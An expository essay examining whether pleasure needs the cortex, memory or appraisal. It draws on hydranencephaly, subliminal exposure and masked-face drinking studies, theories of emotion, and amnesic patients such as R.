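Hydranencephaly destroys most of both cerebral hemispheres during pregnancy, and a sac of fluid takes their place. *Hydranencephaly* puts the condition's frequency at about one in 5,000 continuing pregnancies, though cases are hard to count accurately because other conditions look similar. According to *Hydranencephaly in Neonate With Prenatal Exposure to Alcohol During Pregnancy*, the most widely recognised cause is a blockage of both internal carotid arteries, which cuts off blood to the tissue they supply. Myers produced the condition in monkeys by tying off blood vessels in the necks of fetuses, and doing so earlier in gestation caused more severe damage.

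In hydranencephaly, the thalamus, basal ganglia and brainstem usually survive. The basal ganglia include the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, so a child with the condition may keep hotspots that a decerebrate rat has lost. Some cortex often survives too, typically at the back of the brain, along the midline or on the underside. The amount varies greatly, and how well it works is usually unknown. The surviving cortex could include part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies on the underside of the frontal lobe and contains a hotspot in rats. Most cases are therefore evidence about whether pleasure can exist with very little cortex rather than with none.

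Many doctors have assumed that such children die within weeks. In *Consciousness without cortex*, Aleman and Merker (2014) used the records of a parents' support group to trace 357 people with the diagnosis. A small, roughly constant fraction died in each age bracket, and the oldest was in her thirties. The records probably miss many babies who died before their families could join the group, but they show that long survival is possible.

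Doctors have also commonly classified the children as vegetative, a state in which a person sleeps and wakes but has no awareness. In 1999 the neurologist Alan Shewmon and colleagues challenged this after examining four children in their homes. They judged all four conscious by the criteria of an ordinary neurological examination. They also called the usual diagnosis a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a child believed to be unaware may never get the care and stimulation needed to develop signs of awareness.

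The setting seems to matter, because many caregivers later told Aleman and Merker that their children withdrew or became distressed around strangers. A hospital visit might therefore reveal less than a day at home. If Shewmon's judgement is right about even one child, hydranencephaly does not always prevent consciousness. But a neurological examination relies on responsiveness, and critics doubt that responsiveness proves feeling in a brain with this condition.

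### Merker's case for the upper brainstem

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker got to know these families before building a theory around their children. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* quotes his account of reading more than 26,000 messages from an internet support group. In October 2004 he joined five of the families for a week that included visits to Disney World, and recorded four hours of video of the children, who were between ten months and five years old. His impressions agreed with Shewmon's.

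Merker set out the theory in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007). By consciousness he means only the state that any experience requires, however simple. An animal has to combine information about what is around it, what it needs and what it could do next. The cortex can process a lot of this information in parallel, but the animal can usually do only one thing at a time. Merker argues that a system in the upper brainstem combines the information into a single sequence of action and makes experience possible, while the cortex adds most of the detail. He points out that mammals still pursue goals after surgeons have removed the cortex.

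Merker's "upper brainstem" runs from the roof of the midbrain to the base of the diencephalon, the region that contains the thalamus and hypothalamus. The cut that makes a rat decerebrate therefore passes through the middle of his system, so someone can accept his theory and still deny that decerebrate rats feel anything.

Part of his evidence comes from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper, who treated epilepsy by removing pieces of cortex. They used only local anaesthetic and talked to their patients during the surgery. In about 750 operations, removing even large areas never interrupted consciousness. Penfield and Jasper also triggered seizures by accident when they stimulated the cortex with electrodes, but never saw the complete electrical pattern of an absence seizure, in which a person briefly goes blank. Stimulating the middle of the thalamus in cats did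 produce that pattern.

These observations support a role for deep structures in consciousness but don't show that those structures are enough. Every patient kept a large amount of cortex, which may have compensated for the missing part. Penfield and Jasper themselves denied that the deep system works independently of the cortex.

Adults who lose most of the cortex on both sides usually end up in a vegetative state, which is a serious problem for Merker's theory. Merker replies that such damage also disrupts brainstem mechanisms that normally receive signals from the cortex. A brainstem that never had those signals might develop differently. This is plausible, but it limits what the children can show about other stripped-down minds, because copying an adult brain and then deleting the cortex would produce something closer to the injured adult.

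### What caregivers reported

Barb Aleman, who founded the support group, ran the survey online from March 2006 to May 2007. It contained 408 questions, mostly about practical care, and 106 of them had some bearing on whether the children were conscious. The support forums included roughly 200 families, and 108 caregivers took part, but not all answered every question. The table gives some of the results.

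| Question about the child | Caregivers answering | Answered yes |
|---|---|---|
| Feels pain? | 92 | 96% |
| Hears? | 95 | 93% |
| Cries? | 99 | 91% |
| Smiles? | 95 | 89% |
| Recognises certain voices? | 91 | 88% |
| Shows signs of "wanting more" during play? | 91 | 34% |
| Sees? | 91 | 31%, and a further 39% "sometimes" |
| Shows awareness of own body? | 90 | 24% |
| Has ever turned to, touched or rubbed a part that hurt? | 90 | 9% |

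Of 98 caregivers asked about the child's general mood, 58 chose "happy", 25 "quiet" and 13 "irritable", while two could not tell. Their written answers describe smiles and laughter that depended on the situation. One boy smiled at familiar voices but not at strangers' voices, and another laughed out loud for his mother. Such reactions require some learning and are much richer than licking at a sweet taste.

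The survey's main weakness is that caregivers were interpreting the behavior of children they loved. They volunteered through support forums, so the families of the least responsive children may have been less likely to take part. Caregivers of the 29 children who had died answered from memory. No independent observer checked the answers, and the survey had no comparison group, such as children whom doctors judged vegetative for other reasons.

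Aleman and Merker reply that biased parents would have exaggerated more. Almost all the parents said their child felt pain, yet 91% had never seen the child touch the place that hurt. Most also said the child did not give hugs or kisses. They reported good hearing but poor sight, which fits the anatomy, because the condition often damages the optic nerves but spares the brainstem's system for hearing. These answers suggest that the parents observed carefully. They give less reason to trust the reports about mood, because anatomy cannot confirm that a child is happy and parents have an especially strong reason to believe it.

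The contrast between hearing and sight also answers the objection that surviving scraps of cortex explain what the children can do. The auditory cortex is almost always missing, while parts of the visual cortex often survive. If those remnants were responsible, the children should see well and hear badly. But this argument applies only to hearing and sight, so the remnants might still contribute to pleasure.

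Another argument in the paper is less convincing. Sixty percent of 101 caregivers said that their child sometimes had blank spells, and most found it easy to tell when the child was "back". Aleman and Merker conclude that the child must be returning to consciousness, but a sceptic can say that the child simply becomes responsive again.

The low figure for body awareness suggests that a child might be happy with only a limited self-model. Still, most of the children had poor sight and severe difficulty moving, so they may have been aware of their bodies without being able to show it.

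### Solms and Michel on feeling without a cortex

Nearly all neuroscientists agree that consciousness in a healthy person depends on both the cortex and the structures below it, and that damage to certain parts of the brainstem eliminates consciousness. They disagree about whether these lower structures only keep the cortex active or can support some experience by themselves.

The neuropsychologist Mark Solms thinks feeling arises in the brainstem. In Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*, he argues that feelings evolved when animals had many competing needs, such as food, sleep and safety, and had to keep deciding which was most urgent. The structures he considers responsible are more than 500 million years old, much older than the mammalian cortex. Solms has spent time with children who have hydranencephaly, and he thinks their behavior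 is the same kind of evidence of feeling as the behavior of pet cats and dogs.

The evidence from cats and dogs isn't quite the same, because they have a cortex. The philosopher Matthias Michel gives great weight to that difference. He attributes consciousness to mammals and to birds, which have a structure with a similar function, but not to fish or insects. He says that even an experience of dim light "would require something like the cortex".

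Michel relies largely on research into vision. Signals from the eye first pass through the brain's visual areas without awareness, and people report seeing something only when later feedback circulates within the cortex. In blindsight, people with damage to the primary visual cortex respond to things they insist they cannot see. Freeman, Odegaard and colleagues (2025), in *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception*, describe a patient, G.Y., who got 75% of answers right in a visual task but could not bet sensibly on which answers were right. Perhaps deep brain structures likewise make a child with hydranencephaly smile without any feeling.

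Blindsight shows that complex responses can occur without experience, but not that this happens in the children. Unlike G.Y., who could say that he saw nothing, the children cannot say what they feel. People with blindsight also do much worse when asked whether something is there than when forced to choose between two possibilities, whereas the children smile and laugh without anyone forcing a choice.

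Solms replies that feelings, unlike vision, are conscious by their nature. But even if nothing counts as a feeling unless it is conscious, one can still ask whether the children have feelings or only unconscious states that produce the same behavior. Much the same disagreement appeared on a philosophy blog, in Piccinini's *Consciousness in Children without Cerebral Cortex*. The grandmother of a girl who had learned to say two words asked how emotion could exist without consciousness, and a commenter answered that responsiveness and voluntary control might not even be evidence of felt experience.

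The children's behavior makes it more likely that they feel something than if they only reacted to tastes. How much more likely depends on whether one already thinks the cortex is necessary for feeling. The neuroscientist Anil Seth still leans towards the view that consciousness depends on the cortex, but he told Scientific American that he would not be "terribly surprised" if deeper structures fully supported some basic forms of it.

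### What focused ultrasound could settle

Michel agrees with Daniel Freeman, a neurophysiologist who favours the deeper structures, that transcranial focused ultrasound could test their disagreement. It sends pressure waves through the skull to change the activity of neurons in a small target. At 500 kilohertz the wavelength in tissue is about three millimetres, which is roughly the smallest spot the method can target, though in practice the affected region is larger. Magnetic stimulation is less precise and cannot target deep structures.

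Freeman and colleagues show why this matters using pain, which might arise in the anterior cingulate cortex, in the periaqueductal gray of the midbrain, or only when both are active. Because the two regions are connected, stimulating one changes activity in the other, so researchers can't tell from a report of pain which one produced it. An experimenter who could excite one region while suppressing the other might find out. Michel says he would be "blown away" if someone who had lost the feeling of pain through cortical damage regained it during stimulation below the cortex.

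A similar experiment could test pleasure. Researchers have already aimed ultrasound at the human nucleus accumbens. If they could produce pleasure by targeting it while suppressing the orbitofrontal cortex, that would be good evidence that liking does not become a feeling in that part of the cortex.

Results so far concern alertness and vision more than feeling. In *Targeting central thalamus with transcranial ultrasound reduces arousal in healthy volunteers*, Hopkins, Cain and colleagues (2026) tested 27 people. Responses in a vigilance task were about nine milliseconds slower after stimulation of the central thalamus than after a sham treatment, and the odds of a lapse in attention were 1.6 times as high. The result confirms that the thalamus affects arousal, which both sides accept.

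*Role of thalamus in human conscious perception revealed by low-intensity focused ultrasound* (2025) reports that stimulating another part of the thalamus made people better at recognising barely visible objects. That part has strong connections to the frontal and parietal cortex, so the improvement may have depended on those connections. *Neuroscientists identify key gatekeeper of human consciousness* (Dolan, 2025) describes electrode recordings from five patients, in which parts of the thalamus became active earlier and more strongly when the patients were aware of an image. But the researchers think these parts influence the prefrontal cortex, so Michel could say that the experience arises there.

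The few ultrasound tests of feeling are inconclusive. *Dose-Escalation Study of Amygdalar Transcranial Focused Ultrasound in Healthy Volunteers* found only inconsistent signs of an effect on emotion. *The efficacy and mechanisms of low-intensity transcranial ultrasound stimulation on pain* describes an experiment in which stimulating the anterior thalamus of healthy people did not change how they rated pain at the time. The experiments on pain and pleasure would also require researchers to predict whether a pattern of ultrasound will excite or suppress neurons, and they cannot yet do this reliably. Freeman and Michel plan to start with the visual cortex, according to MIT News' *This new tool could tell us how consciousness works*.

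Even if the method works, researchers could only suppress cortical areas one at a time and ask the person whether the pleasure was still there, because someone whose whole cortex was suppressed could not answer.

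## Liking without thinking in experiments on unseen faces and shapes

Healthy adults can say what they feel, unlike decerebrate rats and most children with hydranencephaly. Psychologists can't remove thought from an adult's mind, but they can flash a picture so briefly that the person doesn't know what it showed. If the picture still changes what the person prefers or does, some positive reactions don't depend on deliberate thought. Those reactions might still depend on appraisal, which can be fast and unconscious.

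### Octagons flashed for a thousandth of a second

People often like a tune, a face or a pattern more after seeing or hearing it several times. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect, and many used to explain it by learning, on the view that getting to know a thing makes it pleasant. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980), in *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized*, tested whether the effect would still occur if people learned too little to recognise what they had seen.

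The experimenters made 20 irregular black octagons and divided them into two sets of ten. Each of 24 people watched one set, with each octagon flashed five times in random order. Each flash lasted one millisecond, and filters dimmed it. The experimenters then showed each person ten pairs of octagons, one old and one new, for one second per pair. They asked which octagon the person liked better and which had appeared before. Half the people answered the question about liking first.

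People identified the old octagon 48% of the time, no better than guessing, but they liked it better than the new one 60% of the time. Sixteen of the 24 people preferred the old octagons overall, while only five recognised them more often than chance. They were more confident in their preferences than in their memories.

These results show that an experience can influence a preference without leaving a memory that the person can use. But they don't show that anyone enjoyed the octagons, because nobody asked the participants how they felt, and a person who has to choose between two dull shapes can pick one without feeling any pleasure.

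The preference may even depend on a kind of inference. *Pupil Response and the Subliminal Mere Exposure Effect* (Yoshimoto, Imai and colleagues, 2014) describes a popular explanation in which the brain processes a familiar pattern more easily and the person mistakes this ease for a preference. The researchers measured people's pupils, which widen with mental effort, while unrecognisable patterns appeared. The pupils were smaller on average when the patterns later produced a preference, as this explanation predicts.

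Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect with unseen pictures. Fox and Burns ran three experiments and found no increase in liking for things that people could not recognise. De Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013), in *Exposure Is Not Enough*, also criticise the usual check on awareness, a recognition test given afterwards. The test measures memory, so a person who saw a shape and then forgot it would be counted as never having seen it.

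De Zilva and colleagues therefore asked about awareness after every exposure. They showed a picture to one eye while flashing bright patterns to the other, which can keep the picture out of awareness for a second or more. In their first experiment, with abstract contours, up to 20 unseen exposures did not make a contour more pleasant. Visible exposures did, but the increase was small and did not differ reliably from the result for unseen ones. In the second experiment, with faces, visible faces became more pleasant with repetition and unseen faces did not, and this difference was significant. Sixty-four percent of the participants had noticed at least one face that the flashing patterns were supposed to hide.

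The flashing patterns may suppress a picture more thoroughly than a brief flash does, as de Zilva and colleagues acknowledge, so the two methods may not test the same thing. The mere exposure effect has much better support when people can see the pictures. *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) combined results from 81 articles and found that liking rises with repetition and eventually falls.

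### Unseen smiles and a lemon-lime drink

Choosing between octagons has no consequences for the person choosing. In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) asked whether an unseen picture could change something that matters more, such as how much of an unfamiliar liquid a person drinks.

In the first of two studies, 39 students rated their thirst and then judged whether a series of neutral faces were male or female. Just before each neutral face, another face appeared for 16 milliseconds. For eight trials in a row, these hidden faces were all happy, all neutral or all angry. The students then received a pitcher of lemon-lime drink and took as much as they wanted, while a scale secretly recorded the amount. They also rated how pleasant and how aroused they felt, some before drinking and some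 after.

In the second study, 29 other students took a single sip and rated the drink. They described their mood with 20 adjectives, such as "excited" and "irritable". The experimenters also tested whether people could pick out the hidden faces. People scored 52% in the first study and 54% in the second, and neither score differed significantly from chance.

The table gives the results for thirsty participants. The hidden faces had no significant effect on people who were not thirsty.

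| Measure | After angry faces | After happy faces |
|---|---|---|
| Amount poured | 37 ml | 79 ml |
| Amount drunk | 12 ml | 46 ml |
| Pleasantness of mood (−5 to 5) | 2.34 | 1.70 |
| Price they would pay for a can | 10 cents | 38 cents |
| How much more they wanted (0 to 5) | 0.98 | 2.0 |

The difference in mood was not significant, and it was the opposite of what was expected: people who had been shown smiles reported feeling slightly worse. Thirsty people showed no change on any of the 20 adjectives either.

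The numbers are less precise than they look. They are regression estimates for someone one standard deviation thirstier than average, not averages from a separate thirsty group. The price estimate comes only from people who rated the drink before their mood, about half of a small sample. When the experimenters repeated the procedure with the opposite expression, the faces had no significant effect. Winkielman and colleagues suggest that people may have become used to the faces.

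Hidden smiling faces made thirsty people want more of the drink and willing to pay more for it, but the faces did not change how delicious people rated it in either study. Similarly, rats given extra dopamine pursue sugar harder without liking it more. *What is an unconscious emotion* (Berridge and Winkielman, 2003) presents subliminal effects on drinking as a case of unconscious "liking", but the ratings fit unconscious wanting at least as well. Winkielman and colleagues propose that thirst gives a drink some incentive value, and that a hidden smile or scowl briefly multiplies that value up or down.

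There are also doubts about the research that the drinking studies built on. In Replication Index's *Unconscious emotions mindless citations of questionable evidence* (2021), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack examines a 1993 paper by Sheila Murphy and Robert Zajonc, which reported that hidden smiles made people rate Chinese characters more favourably. In the first study, 16 people saw the hidden faces, and all four comparisons were only just significant, with t-values between 2.23 and 2.59 against a threshold of 2.13. Measurements of a real effect in so few people would normally vary more. Schimmack's own similar experiments, with pictures of beaches and dirty toilets, failed. He also found it impossible to hide smiles completely on a computer screen.

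He was criticising the 1993 paper, but the drinking studies used similar faces and also had small samples. Lahteenmaki (2015) concluded that recognising whether something is good or bad depends on seeing it consciously and comes after recognising what kind of thing it is. This counts even more strongly against the idea that feeling comes before thinking.

### Zajonc, Lazarus and the meaning of "cognition"

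Most psychologists in 1980 assumed that a person must identify an object and weigh its features before liking or disliking it. In *Feeling and Thinking*, Zajonc used the octagon experiment to support the broader claim that "preferences need no inferences". He thought a vague positive or negative reaction often comes first, from a system partly independent of the one that identifies things. A listener might like a piece of music, for example, before working out what it is.

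Richard Lazarus, the best-known defender of appraisal, disagreed. In *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion* (1991), he argued that appraisal is both necessary and sufficient to cause emotion. Knowledge alone is not sufficient, because someone may know that a bus is late and feel nothing unless the delay matters to them. But Lazarus allowed that appraisal could be automatic and occur outside awareness. If he is right, people who cannot say what they saw may still have evaluated it.

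The experiment with hidden faces fits this reply well. Smiles and scowls signal different attitudes in another person, and they could not have had different effects unless the brain had somehow distinguished them. Even with the octagons, the brain had to register that one shape was more familiar than another. The participants were not aware of the pictures, but nothing in either procedure prevented unconscious appraisal.

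Leventhal and Scherer (1987), in *The Relationship of Emotion to Cognition*, concluded that the dispute over Zajonc's claim that feeling doesn't require cognition was largely about definitions. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had defined cognition as all the processes by which sensory input is "transformed, reduced, elaborated, stored, recovered, and used". Under that definition, even a rat's response to sugar involves cognition. If "cognition" means conscious reasoning, Zajonc's claim is much easier to accept. Kappas (2006), in *Appraisals are direct, immediate, intuitive, and unwitting…and some are reflective…*, adds that Magda Arnold, who introduced appraisal into the theory of emotion, had meant something direct and intuitive by the term from the start. Kappas thinks her theory is completely consistent with Zajonc's data.

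Zajonc and Lazarus were also explaining different things. Zajonc set aside anger, guilt, shame and surprise to concentrate on preferences, while Lazarus (1984), in *On the primacy of cognition*, questioned whether sensory preferences should count as emotions. Both could be right if a sweet taste can please without appraisal but pride requires it. Someone building hedonium needs only one kind of pleasure, so they could then choose a simple one that requires no appraisal.

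Clarifying the terms leaves one disagreement, about whether anything can feel good to a mind that evaluates nothing, even unconsciously. If some appraisal is necessary, it might be very simple, such as telling familiar from unfamiliar, which takes far less machinery than planning. But an appraisal in Lazarus's sense concerns what an event means for someone's well-being, so anyone building such a mind would have to keep something for which events could go well or badly.

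### What a mind without appraisal would have

Theories of emotion give very different answers about what would be left if appraisal were missing.

Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer proposed in 1962 that an emotion consists of bodily arousal and an interpretation of it. They injected people with adrenaline, misled some of them about its effects, and put them in a room with an actor who behaved either euphorically or angrily. *Differential Hemispheric Lateralization of Emotions and Related Display Behaviors* (Ross, 2021) describes people in such experiments as reporting emotions that suit the social situation rather than the drug. On this theory, a mind unable to interpret its arousal would have a racing heart, or some equivalent, but no emotion, including happiness.

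Later experiments did not support this. In 1979 Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo gave people adrenaline without explaining its effects, and an actor who behaved euphorically did not make them happier. That same year, Christina Maslach used hypnosis to produce unexplained arousal and found that people tended to feel bad whatever mood the actor was in. Even in the original experiment, people given adrenaline and no explanation were not reliably more euphoric than people given a placebo. If unexplained arousal is unpleasant in itself, valence can exist before interpretation. But a person whose heart is pounding for no apparent reason may suspect that something is wrong, and that suspicion is already an appraisal.

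James Russell's theory is much more favourable to hedonium. Russell holds that people are always in some state of core affect, which combines feeling good or bad with feeling activated or calm. As with body temperature, people notice it mainly when it changes or becomes extreme. It does not have to be about anything, and it exists before anyone labels it or finds a cause for it. A mind without appraisal could therefore feel good, although it could not be glad about a promotion or proud of a child. The ratings of pleasantness and arousal in the first drinking study measure roughly what Russell means by core affect, and the hidden faces changed neither rating.

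Lisa Feldman Barrett accepts something like core affect but ties it to the regulation of the body. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain continually predicts what the body will need, and affect is how this regulation feels. The brain turns affect into joy, anger or fear by applying concepts learned from past experience. A mind without those concepts could have pleasant feelings but not joy. It would still need a body to regulate, or at least signals like a body's.

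Barrett is less sympathetic to the idea of removing cognition and keeping affect. *Affect is a form of cognition*, which she wrote with Seth Duncan, adopts Neisser's broad definition of cognition and suggests that the distinction between affect and cognition may be "rooted in function rather than in nature". If so, an engineer who removed everything cognitive would also remove pleasure. This makes the proposal harder to state but doesn't refute it, because it would still be possible to remove particular abilities, such as language or planning.

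Jaak Panksepp thought that old circuits beneath the cortex produce several primary affects, including the joy of play, without interpretation. On this view, a mind that kept one of these circuits would have real pleasure, however little it understood. Berridge (2003) points out in *Pleasures of the brain* that Panksepp would call a circuit emotional only if it could generate feelings with valence. Berridge objects that this definition makes it hard to distinguish felt emotional reactions from unfelt ones. Panksepp also interpreted the 50-kilohertz calls of tickled rats as a kind of laughter, but Berridge notes that rats make similar calls when one invades another's territory.

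Joseph LeDoux and Richard Brown defend the theory least favourable to hedonium. According to their higher-order theory, published in 2017, circuits beneath the cortex unconsciously detect threats and rewards and control the body's responses. An emotion is felt only when networks in the cortex represent this activity as happening to oneself. They write mostly about fear. If pleasure works the same way, a mind with only the lower-level circuits would have liking reactions but no pleasure.

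The drinkers fit LeDoux and Brown's higher-order theory, since something changed their behavior, apparently without their feeling it. But experiments like this one give higher-order theories an advantage, because they count only feelings that participants notice and report, and noticing one's own state is close to what LeDoux and Brown think a feeling requires. A feeling without any higher-order representation would have gone unrecorded, so the experiment could not have produced evidence against these theories.

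### Pleasure as an attitude

Theories that define pleasure as an attitude also require even a very simple mind to have certain capacities, such as belief. Fred Feldman holds that people take pleasure in a state of affairs when they enjoy it, are pleased about it or are glad that it is happening. *Clearing our Minds for Hedonic Phenomenalism* (Buscicchi and van der Deijl-Kloeg, 2025) emphasises that this theory involves belief. A carpenter who is pleased to be cutting a joint must believe, at least in the back of his mind, that he is cutting it. In one formulation by Chris Heathwood, a person is pleased that something is so when they believe it is so and want it to be so for its own sake.

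A system that cannot believe or want anything has no pleasure on either theory, whatever its reward circuits do. The requirement may be less strict for bodily pleasures. A baby enjoying milk probably does not believe a proposition about milk, and Heathwood seems to allow the desire to be directed at a sensation instead. But the system must still represent its sensation in some way and be in favour of it. Whether liking circuits do this alone depends on what a desire requires.

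Defenders of the felt-quality theory reply that an attitude without a good feeling is not what people mean by pleasure. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer imagine someone who reads that bed nets have saved children from malaria and is pleased, but has no warm glow or other good feeling. They cannot see why this belief should count towards the reader's happiness. Daniel Haybron says attitude theories "take the fun out of pleasure". Someone might also enjoy an unfamiliar scent without having wanted it beforehand. Heathwood answers that the desire can arise during the experience, but Buscicchi and van der Deijl-Kloeg consider this speculative without evidence of such desires.

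They also appeal to Berridge's finding that wanting and liking can change independently. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because wanting in Berridge's sense makes a rat work for more sugar, while desire in Heathwood's sense is for a sensation the person is already having. Drugs that change this kind of wanting may not affect that desire.

Their main argument concerns cheerfulness. An attitude is always about something, but people can be cheerful without being cheerful about anything. If such a mood is pleasant, not every pleasure is an attitude. An attitude theorist can reply that the mood has a very general object, such as the world or life as a whole. Buscicchi and van der Deijl-Kloeg think this reply fails for the bliss that some meditators report when their minds seem otherwise empty. Ordinary cheerfulness is weaker evidence against attitude theories, because a cheerful person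 tends to look favourably on whatever comes up.

### Reactions without feelings

The drinking studies were meant to show how much a simple emotional process can do without consciousness. Thirsty people drank 46 ml after happy faces and 29 ml after neutral ones, but their mood did not change. This is a problem for hedonium, because if a positive reaction can affect behavior without changing mood, then finding a similar reaction in a much simpler system is poor evidence that the system feels anything. Winkielman and Berridge (2004), in *Unconscious emotion*, consider the results consistent with the idea that such reactions are older than conscious awareness.

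Some neurological patients show a more dramatic separation between outward reaction and feeling. Ross describes people whose brain damage makes them laugh or cry at trivial events. Their laughter looks completely real, but most say it doesn't reflect any emotion, and many find it embarrassing. Unlike the drinkers, they have an obvious outward reaction that they can compare with how they feel. Their condition is also a reason to be cautious about inferring pleasure from the smiles of children who cannot describe their feelings.

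Neither case proves that a positive reaction in a stripped-down mind would be unfelt. The drinkers' mood may have changed too slightly for a questionnaire to detect in so few people, and Winkielman and colleagues accept that negative results are never conclusive. The feeling might also have been present but inaccessible to the processes people use to answer questions. A mind without those processes could then have pleasures it could never report. This possibility is hard to refute, but for the same reason the experiment provides no evidence for it. And if the faces affected only wanting, the drinkers had no extra pleasure, felt or unfelt, and the study provides little evidence about pleasure.

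Experiments in which people do feel a change provide better evidence for pleasure without deliberate thought. In 2000, Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc flashed patterns too briefly for people to recognise them. People shown a few patterns repeatedly reported a better mood than people shown many different patterns once each. If the result is reliable, people can feel better without knowing why. But everyone in the experiment had an intact brain, so unconscious appraisal might have produced the good mood.

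## Happiness in patients who cannot remember its cause

People can be in a good mood without knowing why, either because they never consciously noticed the cause, such as patterns flashed too briefly to recognise, or because they have forgotten it. The brain needs the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, to store new memories. Someone who has lost it on both sides may forget a conversation or a film within minutes. If that person stays happy after the memory has gone, feeling happy does not depend on remembering the cause.

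### Films that the patients forgot

*Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia* (Feinstein, Duff and Tranel, 2010) compared five healthy people with five who had severe amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus.

All participants watched about 20 minutes of sad film clips on one day and about 20 minutes of happy clips on another. According to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*, the sad clips included the funeral in *Steel Magnolias*, and the happy ones included practical jokes from *America's Funniest Home Videos*. Five to ten minutes after the last clip, the researchers tested what participants remembered. Participants also answered a detailed questionnaire about their current feelings before the clips, straight after them, after the memory test, and about half an hour later.

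Healthy people recalled about 30 details of the clips, six to eight times as many as the patients, according to Medical Xpress (2010). Yet all five patients had laughed and smiled at the comedy and frowned or cried at the sad scenes, and the feelings outlasted the memories. Their happiness lasted 20 to 30 minutes, about as long as the healthy group's, and their sadness lasted longer than the healthy group's. National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade* describes one woman who cried for several minutes at the sad clips. She later could not remember a single detail of them, but she stayed sad for well over half an hour. BioEdge quotes Feinstein as saying that in two patients the feelings did not decay at all.

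Feinstein suspects that the sadness lingered because the patients could not work out where it came from and so could not deal with it. Another patient said in an interview that when she felt very sad she had to find out why, but with good feelings, "You just kind of accept them." Merel Kindt, who studies how drugs affect fearful memories, pointed out that the researchers could easily have tested Feinstein's explanation by telling the patients why they were sad. They didn't, so it remains a guess. If it is right, a good mood may depend even less than a bad one on knowing its cause.

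All five patients had the effect, but five people are too few to show how strong it is. A healthy person who remembers watching a comedy may report a good mood because it seems expected. A patient who has forgotten the comedy has less reason to do so, which makes the patients' answers more trustworthy in this respect.

A harder problem is that the researchers tested only explicit memory, which people can consciously recall and describe. Some trace of the comedy that the patients couldn't recall might have kept them cheerful. Even if no such trace existed, something in the brain or body must have carried the mood forward for half an hour, and nobody knows what. But an event can have a lasting effect without leaving a record of itself, as when a stone stays warm after sunset, so whatever carried the mood need not have been a memory of the comedy.

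The results are also relevant to theories that define pleasure as an attitude. Half an hour after the comedy, a patient who recalled nothing of it could hardly have been pleased about it. Fred Feldman would have to say that the patient was pleased about something else, as attitude theorists say of cheerfulness with no obvious object. Chris Heathwood's theory is easier to reconcile with the results, because it requires only that people want a sensation while they are having it. Neither theory requires a memory of how the pleasure began.

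### The same result in other patients

Edmarie Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Daniel Tranel repeated the experiment in 2014 with 17 people who probably had Alzheimer's disease and 17 people without dementia. Most of the patients had more memory left than the original five. Ten had very mild dementia and seven had mild dementia, according to Videnscenter for Demens' *Robust følelsesmæssig erindring ved Alzheimers sygdom*. Four patients could not recall anything about the films. Discover reports that all four still felt sad after the memory test, and three still did 30 minutes later. Similarly, patients reported happiness for some time after they had forgotten most or all of the happy clips.

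Feinstein and Tranel took part in both experiments, so a result from other researchers is useful. *Emotional memory for basic emotions in amnesia*, a thesis from Bangor University, used stories instead of films to produce anger, fear, sadness and happiness in 20 people with Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder. Half an hour later they remembered very little of the stories, but they could still re-experience the emotions. The thesis also concludes that valence, meaning whether something felt good or bad, is the most durable part of an emotional memory and lasts better than which emotion it was.

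Hippocampal damage does not seem to dull emotion in general. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* describes patients whose skin responses during moral decisions were stronger than normal. Both the patients and their relatives rated the patients as more emotional and more socially anxious than before their illness. The patients also seem to score higher on measures of anxiety and depression. So they are not especially happy people, but they can still feel happy when something amusing happens.

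### Patients B and R

The five Iowa patients had damage largely confined to the hippocampus. Encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, did far more damage in two other patients, B and R. Both lost most or all of the hippocampus and much of the limbic cortex, a region along the inner edges of the hemispheres that many scientists have associated with emotion.

The disease also destroyed B's entire insula on both sides. Some neuroscientists had considered this hidden fold of cortex necessary for every feeling. In *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula* (2013), Damasio, Damasio and Tranel reported that all aspects of B's feelings were intact. They propose that structures below the cortex produce basic feelings, and that the cortex mostly connects those feelings to activities such as imagining and making decisions. Mark Solms and Bjorn Merker also attribute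 feeling to deep structures. B is weaker evidence for that view than a child with hydranencephaly would be, because much of B's cortex was undamaged.

Researchers have published more detail about R, whom some papers call Roger. He developed herpes simplex encephalitis in 1980, at age 28. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula*, estimate from scans that he has lost about 90% of his insula and 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex, a region that often becomes active during emotion and pain. He has also lost both amygdalas and much of his medial prefrontal cortex. The disease largely spared the brainstem, thalamus, hypothalamus and basal ganglia, and most of the cortex at the back of the brain.

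R's brain damage spared some of the most likely sources of pleasure. His nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum are smaller than normal but largely present. If human hotspots are in the same places as those of rats, R has lost nearly all of the one in the insula and all of the one in the olfactory tubercle, but he may have kept the two that researchers have studied most, in the nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum. Part of his left orbitofrontal cortex also survives, including some tissue near the front, where activity correlates with reported pleasure in healthy people. His case therefore can't show whether pleasure needs the orbitofrontal cortex.

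R's parents and sister describe him as always happy, and happier than he was before the infection. He jokes constantly, bowls in a weekly league and listens to a large collection of 1960s records. The infection also damaged frontal areas that help regulate mood and social behavior, so the change in his mood may not be due to his memory loss. His scores on mood questionnaires show normal levels of positive feeling and very little negative feeling. But some of these questionnaires ask how a person has felt over the past two weeks, which R cannot remember.

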